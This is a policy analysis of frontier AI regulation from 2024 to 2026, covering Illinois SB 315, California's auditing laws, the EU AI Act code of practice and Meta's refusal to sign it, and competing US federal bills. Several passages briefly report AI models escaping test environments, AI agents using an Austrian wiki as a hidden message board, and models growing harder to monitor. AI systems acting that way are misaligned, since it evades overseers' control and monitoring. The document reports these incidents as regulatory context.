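Anthropic's position shifted between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew what standards to use. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the risks were now "clearly here" and compared AI models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground. He wanted qualified outsiders to conduct mandatory tests and the government to have the power to block a model that failed. The Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315 in late May, so the essay did not sway the vote. But the events that prompted it may well have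 influenced legislators directly, in which case those events would explain both the law and the developers' endorsements.

Illinois also benefited from acting third, after California and New York had settled the definitions, thresholds and reporting rules. Developers were already preparing to follow those rules. A company that complied with SB 53 would have little extra to do in Illinois except hire an auditor, and it would have until 2028 to do so. That left opponents arguing only about the audit requirement.

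SB 315 also had the governor's support. Pritzker signalled in advance that he would sign it, whereas Newsom had vetoed one bill with an audit and Hochul had rewritten another bill almost completely. Pritzker accused Congress and the president of being "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", which suggests he wasn't looking for a lighter version. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, but it had no vote in the Illinois legislature.

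Differences between legislatures are a weaker explanation for why the later laws passed. Illinois's lawmakers were nearly unanimous, but frontier AI bills had also passed comfortably in California and New York. Legislators in those two states were willing to regulate, and the hard bargaining was over the final text.

The details of the audit don't explain the result either. The audit dropped from SB 53 was as modest as the one in Illinois, because it too would have tested a company only against its own safety protocol. If anything, it was less public, since the results would have gone to the attorney general.

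With one success and so many differences between the cases, nobody can say how much the two endorsements contributed. A useful comparison would be a state that passed an audit requirement in 2026 over the objections of OpenAI and Anthropic, or one that rejected a requirement they both supported.

### The argument that there are no auditors

Trade associations objected to all of these audits on practical grounds. In a 2025 letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the existing system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent". Financial auditors have professional qualifications, agreed procedures and conflict-of-interest rules, and can lose their licence for misconduct, but AI auditors had almost none of this. The associations in Illinois made much the same argument a year later.

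The objection had some merit, because an audit by a firm that is unqualified, or that depends on the developer for most of its income, could make the developer look safer than it is. The Assembly committee's staff accepted the letter's stated reasons and concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits in California was the lack of a framework for auditors, rather than a lack of interest in auditing.

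Opposition to SB 813 in 2026 makes that conclusion doubtful. The bill proposed a state commission to write standards for AI audits, something the associations had said was missing. TechNet also opposed this bill, arguing that California's standards would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

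Both points about the commission are fair. But the associations had opposed audits because there were no standards, and then opposed a body that would write the standards. NYU's centre has a better answer to the shortage of auditors. It argues that a legal duty with an 18-month delay will create demand for them and give them time to work out their methods.

### California's auditing laws of 2026

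SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to build the auditing profession that California lacks. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets out how the state will designate independent verification organisations (bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks), and AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with California's AI laws.

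Neither law makes a developer undergo an audit. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verification organisation as a condition of developing or releasing a model. To protect auditors' independence, an organisation may take money from the company it assesses only at market rates, and the payment can't depend on the outcome. The organisation must also have no operational dependence on that company.

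SB 813 changed more than any of the other bills. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records its successive versions:

1. In the first text, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models as safe. A developer whose model had a certificate would have enjoyed a legal advantage if someone sued it over an injury, because the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care.
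2. Later versions replaced the attorney general with a state commission. By June 2026 the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for companies that wanted to go well beyond it.
3. The final law has no commission and no presumption in court. The Government Operations Agency will publish criteria for designating verification organisations by 1 January 2028, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

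Only some of these cuts favoured developers. The trade associations had fought the commission, but the presumption of reasonable care, also cut, would have helped any developer facing a lawsuit. In the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence that a court can consider.

Opposition to SB 813 in the legislature faded as the bill changed, which had not happened with SB 1047. The Senate first passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August 2026. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, and several AI safety groups supported it. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, still opposed both laws at the end because national and international standards were still developing.

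The 2025 version of AB 1405, described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), would have created a programme to enrol auditors and take public reports of their misconduct. The agency responsible expected it to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Two Senate committees approved the bill with only three votes against in total. It then waited a year in the Appropriations Committee before the legislature linked it to SB 813.

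OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed them. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic backed them too. The decision was easy for both companies because the laws impose duties on auditors and the state rather than on developers. OpenAI's Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and was now supporting them because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

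In the same statement, OpenAI endorsed AB 1864, a bill to make it harder to use AI to produce a biological weapon. The bill requires companies that make genetic material to order, and manufacturers of the equipment used to make it, to screen what they supply and to whom. Here too, the new duties fall on companies other than the AI developers. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

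California may soon make audits mandatory. A state report published on 18 November 2026 recommends that California set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and release their models. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would also be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom commissioned the report and welcomed its proposals, which in some respects go further than the bill he vetoed in 2024. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments.

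## Did it matter that Meta refused the EU code?

The European Union combines a binding law, like those in the American states, with a voluntary code. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, meaning one that can do many different tasks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives those companies a way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance another way.

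### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for regulators or for businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training material.

Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have to do more. They must tell the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model. They must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's examples of these risks include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic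 risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Meta gave away many of its earlier models, and the Act exempts genuinely open models from some of its documentation requirements. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that Meta's obligations for Muse Wonder, its flagship of October 2026, would depend on whether it published the weights. That choice probably matters less than this implies, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a frontier model is very likely to be one, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

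The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market by 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The extra time applies to Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, but not to the Muse models it has released since April 2026.

### The fight of 2023

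Developers had their best chance of stopping these rules before the Act passed. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested in May that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he took this back within days.

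The more serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of these models, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules. European developers, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued for something similar because they feared the rules would make it harder to catch up with American companies.

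Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments still agreed on binding rules in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The EU's voting system helps explain this outcome. In the Council, where national governments vote, blocking a law like this takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, but they were one country short. None of them had a veto like Newsom's, and all 27 governments eventually backed the deal.

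The opponents failed to prevent the law, but their resistance affected the text and may have helped to weaken it. The Parliament had wanted every developer of such models to assess and reduce their risks, whereas the final Act requires this only of companies whose models pose systemic risk. The three governments had preferred a code, and the Act kept one, but as a way to comply with binding rules.

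### Writing the code

The Act left much of the detail to the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, among them developers, researchers and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

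The EU code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the AI Act requires. Both apply to all providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, and it draws heavily on the safety frameworks that developers had already published. Companies that sign this chapter must write such a framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office on each model before release.

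The code's safety chapter covers part of how a company is run. Its eighth commitment requires the company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors risk management, and who provides assurance that it works. The company must describe this division in its framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

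The clearest public dispute about the drafting was over which risks a company must consider. In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, objecting that the latest draft now made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary" for the most powerful models (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code.

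The final code only partly addressed their objection. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks that the code always treats as systemic. Those four are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The letter shows that the text became weaker on this point, but not that developers asked for the change. The evidence that they had unusual access to the drafters is stronger. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had fewer chances to be heard.

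The drafters had good reason to consult developers, because they needed to know what was technically possible and developers would have to carry out the measures. That does not explain why others should have had less time. Meta had the same access as other developers and still rejected the code, which suggests that developers did not dictate the text. But developers wanted different things, so the others may still have had a good deal of influence.

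### Who signed

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 by April 2026 and 21 by September. Between April and September, the list lost eight names, none of them frontier developers, and gained one. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission's list does not explain the departures.

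| Developer | Position on the code | How it shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all three chapters | By following the code |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | The code for safety, other means for transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Refused | Other means throughout |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not on the list | Other means, for any models they offer in the EU |

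Signing the code is weaker evidence of support than endorsing a bill, because companies that didn't sign still had to comply with the same law, without the code's help. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. OpenAI liked the arrangement enough to suggest that California accept a signature as compliance with the state's own rules. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had resisted binding rules in 2023, both signed.

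xAI's choice is informative because companies could accept the chapters separately. It took on the part about catastrophic risk, which most people would expect to be the heaviest, and rejected the others, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. At least for xAI, the safety rules were not the obstacle. Signing them gave it no protection under other laws, either. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That case rests on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

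### Meta's reasons and the Commission's answer

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes his complaints that the code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

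The second complaint is hard to judge because Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a code that explains how to do this is within its scope. It is more debatable whether every detail is necessary, such as the rules on who inside a company is responsible for what.

The complaint about uncertainty has some support. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the Commission published a report on how to interpret the code's eighth commitment, which identified the division of responsibilities as the part that most needed clarification. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough, while signatories at least know which document the office will use to judge them.

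The Commission's answer was that Meta remained bound by the Act. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the Commission regarded the code as the benchmark for showing compliance. Guidance from the European Commission describes what this means for a company that does not sign:

- It must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office.
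- It must explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code.
- It may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to its models, because the office knows less about how it works.

Following the Commission's suggestion would be awkward for Meta, because it would have to go through the code it rejected and explain how its own approach differs.

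Signatories get more lenient treatment. The AI Office concentrates on whether they follow the code. It also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce that the office chairs.

By refusing to sign, Meta gained some freedom to argue that a particular measure goes beyond the Act, having never promised to follow it. This helps a company that expects a dispute in court, but perhaps only slightly, since a signatory that changes its mind can withdraw.

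### The delay that did not come

Kaplan also backed a letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter, although Mistral later signed the code. The Commission refused at first, then in November 2025 proposed a partial delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

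The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists three changes made by the amendments that passed in 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

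The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties while the rules for model providers already applied. The Omnibus proposal also sought to concentrate more supervision in the AI Office, a change that affected companies like Meta. The office now also oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those integrated into very large online platforms. Meta's assistant fits both descriptions because it runs on Meta's own models inside Facebook and Instagram.

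The Omnibus is therefore mixed evidence about the effect of industry pressure. Companies that wanted a pause got one for a different part of the Act, but the rules for frontier developers stayed largely unchanged.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a company, evaluate its models, order it to reduce their risks, and restrict or recall them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, the maximum would be several billion dollars.

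A company that breaks no safety rule can still be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is a technical discussion with the company, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it had held such discussions since 2025. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from these requests that the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.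 This is close to treating the code as the standard for all companies, including those that didn't sign it.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These details come from an interview with Virkkunen in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

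Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one. Virkkunen said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking informally to the AI Office. This fits the warning that non-signatories would face more questions, but it does not show that Meta was among the recipients, since a company can refuse the code and still talk to the office.

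Signing the code has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about AI agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. Four days later Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

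In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Meta had also reported a model getting beyond its test environment, but Uuk mentions no similar request to Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta faced less scrutiny, since the Commission does not publish all its correspondence.

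By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine, recall or restriction under these powers for any general-purpose model, Meta's or anyone else's. It was still settling the procedure for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft rules published by October, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total. A company would therefore not necessarily escape a fine because the Commission started slowly.

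Some campaigners doubt that the EU will use its powers. In an open letter described by Uuk, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged European leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. This problem affects signatories as much as Meta, because signing the code doesn't verify what a company declares.

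### What Meta publishes instead

Meta has kept publishing safety documents. In April 2026, nine months after refusing the code, it replaced its original framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the original.

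Meta also publishes test results. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* explains why Meta judged the remaining risks of its first Muse model acceptable. Three months later, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) disclosed that a newer version had reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

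Meta's public documents look much like those of companies that signed the code. The most visible gap is that the three areas in Meta's framework don't include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the code specifies. OpenAI signed the code, but its main framework also leaves out persuasion. Meta may address manipulation elsewhere, including in what it sends to the AI Office. Readers can't tell from these documents whether Meta complies, because much of what the code requires goes to regulators rather than the public.

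These documents also don't show that the Act made Meta write them. Meta had promised a framework in Seoul, and California's SB 53 requires it to publish one. But they are evidence that refusing the code didn't mean abandoning the practices in it.

### If more developers had refused

Meta has the same duties after refusing the code, but it has to show compliance in a different way. Meta was the only leading American developer to refuse the whole code, so its case is a limited test of whether the code needed developers' backing. The AI Office can examine one company's alternative in detail, but it would have struggled to examine six. The code would also have been a less convincing benchmark if no important developer had accepted it.

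Under the Act, the Commission could have issued common rules to put the duties into practice if the experts had failed to finish an adequate code in time. Developers that boycotted the code would have risked getting rules they had less say over. That risk gave even companies that disliked the law a reason to help draft the code and sign it.

The signatures are also limited evidence of developers' power, because the six large companies that accepted the whole code were choosing between two ways of obeying an existing law. To escape the duties altogether, a developer would have to stop offering its models in the EU or persuade legislators to amend the Act. The delay to the high-risk rules shows that the second option is possible.

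## Why has Congress not passed the rules developers asked for?

The US Congress has passed no binding rules for frontier models, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for some at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. The EU was still writing its own rules at the time and had binding ones by 2024. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits of whether companies met them. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

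Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), who led the hearing, took up the idea. In September 2023 they published an outline under which developers of models like GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. According to Sen. Blumenthal's office, a licence would depend on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

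That month Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives in a closed meeting and asked whether the government needed to help regulate AI. Everyone raised a hand. The following May, Schumer's group of senators published a "roadmap" that recommended more research spending and left the rules to committees, and Congress did not go on to pass a licensing law.

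Two years after Altman made his request, Congress had not acted on it, and he no longer wanted the central part of it. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 several developers instead wanted Congress to protect them from state AI laws. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in March for federal action to override those laws. The version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that passed the House in May would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with any federal safety rules.

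The developers split over this moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. Anthropic opposed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and publish plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

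Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, but she soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. But the defeat is good evidence that large developers can't simply get what they want from Congress. Under the special rules for budget bills, the moratorium needed a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Semafor attributes the failure to opposition inside the Republican Party. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

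House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. It also asked for a draft federal law that would override state rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later.

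By June 2026 OpenAI was promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then builds a national standard on them. This was a real change from asking for relief from state rules, but it also suited the circumstances, since Congress had twice refused to override state laws and Illinois's legislature had just passed the strictest one yet.

### The federal bills of 2026

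Six texts show the range of what Congress could have considered by early December 2026. None has become law, and this Congress ends in early January.

| Text | Sponsors | Main duty or power | Developers' positions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent checks | OpenAI supported parts of the original | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte |
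| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D) | A board with enforceable standards and early access to models | No endorsement known | Blocked from quick passage on 29 September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Testing of advanced AI by the Energy Department | No endorsement known | No floor vote |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Approval required before a model's release | No endorsement known | Introduced on 3 December |
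| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies and binding standards | No endorsement known | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Outside evaluators, with blocking only by court order | Anthropic circulated it | Under revision |

The FRONTIER Act got furthest in building a coalition. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties increase with the size of the company, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

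- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation that assesses it continuously. About five companies are this big.

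According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State penalties are much lighter, topping out at a few million dollars. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the June draft, explained that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model if a verifier found it too dangerous to release.

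The original bill didn't set technical standards. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considered this a strength, because licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. But if the government never says how safe a model must be, it has to hope that the verifiers set a high standard.

The original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts now also leave stronger state laws in place, and call this a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

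The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to Altman's 2023 request, since it would require a form of licence for each advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, three and a half years after the hearing, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act is probably the most demanding. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Companies would be liable when their models harmed others through unintended actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

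The older Hawley-Blumenthal bill, from September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. In September 2026 its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Another bipartisan bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

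### OpenAI's request of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. Lehane, the company's policy chief, wanted the rules to require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting from the few laboratories building the most capable models. He wanted start-ups to be exempt and did not want the rules to become a way of restricting open models.

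The statement endorsed four California bills by name but no federal bill. Lehane wrote only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The company had been just as careful in July. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called Obernolte and Trahan's proposal "a productive step forward" and described many of its provisions as "worthy of support".

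Six days after the September statement, Lehane gave a more specific position for OpenAI at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, where he supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate, but also reports that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill. That support is qualified, because it leaves open which parts OpenAI would want Congress to remove.

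### What the companies and campaigners want

OpenAI, Anthropic and the main campaign groups all favour a federal law with outside checks on developers, but they disagree about who should decide what is safe.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's October draft | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-set standards | National requirements, with federal experts leading the testing | No power for the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or safe models | Mandatory standards set and enforced by the government |
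| Power to block a release | No veto for the evaluator in the June blueprint; shared rules on when to slow or stop requested in September | Only through a federal court, to prevent an imminent catastrophe | Enforceable standards, without a specific blocking procedure |
| State laws | A single national regime built on state laws, which continue until Congress acts | Federal law overrides state frontier safety laws | A federal minimum that states may exceed |

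OpenAI's proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in its markup of the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that CAISI couldn't block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be much weaker if CAISI were understaffed. The institute also questioned the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the work faster and more independently.

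The September letter to Senate leaders came from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups, including the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws, and called these the minimum they would expect. OpenAI accepts the audits and at least the principle of public standards, so its biggest disagreement with the groups is over state laws. Lehane worries about a "patchwork" of state laws and thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

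Anthropic's position is harder to summarise because its public statements and its draft bill point in different directions. The draft would have made it difficult for the government to use the blocking power that Amodei had called for in June. The process would have worked like this:

1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. Developers may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.
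2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk tells the department within 72 hours. The risk must involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
3. If the department wants to block the model, it must persuade a federal court with its own detailed case.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

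The first two steps come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), and the other two come from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the September letter, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

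Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. If he's right, passing the draft could make the public less safe. Hashim gives the draft credit for its rules on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment, which improve on the original FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have removed state laws without a good federal replacement, and Anthropic's own draft would have replaced those laws with a regulator that could never set a standard.

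Hashim suspects that Anthropic was protecting itself after the Trump administration targeted it. This is a plausible reason for putting a court between the government and a developer, because an official who can block any model could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

### How one senator stopped Warner's bill

As a member of the minority party, Warner could not schedule a vote on his AI Safety Board bill, so on 29 September he tried unanimous consent, a shortcut the Senate uses for much of its routine business. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected. Senators often make these requests expecting an objection, since this forces an opponent to block a popular idea in public. The episode therefore doesn't show that Warner's bill would have passed without Cruz, or how many senators supported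 it.

Warner could ask again and promised to keep pushing, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

Cruz's objections weren't simply partisan. The next day he blocked a bill from Blackburn, a fellow Republican and his former negotiating partner, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Cruz had wanted to limit AI regulation long before Warner's request, so his objections can be explained without assuming that a developer asked for them.

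### Which explanation fits best?

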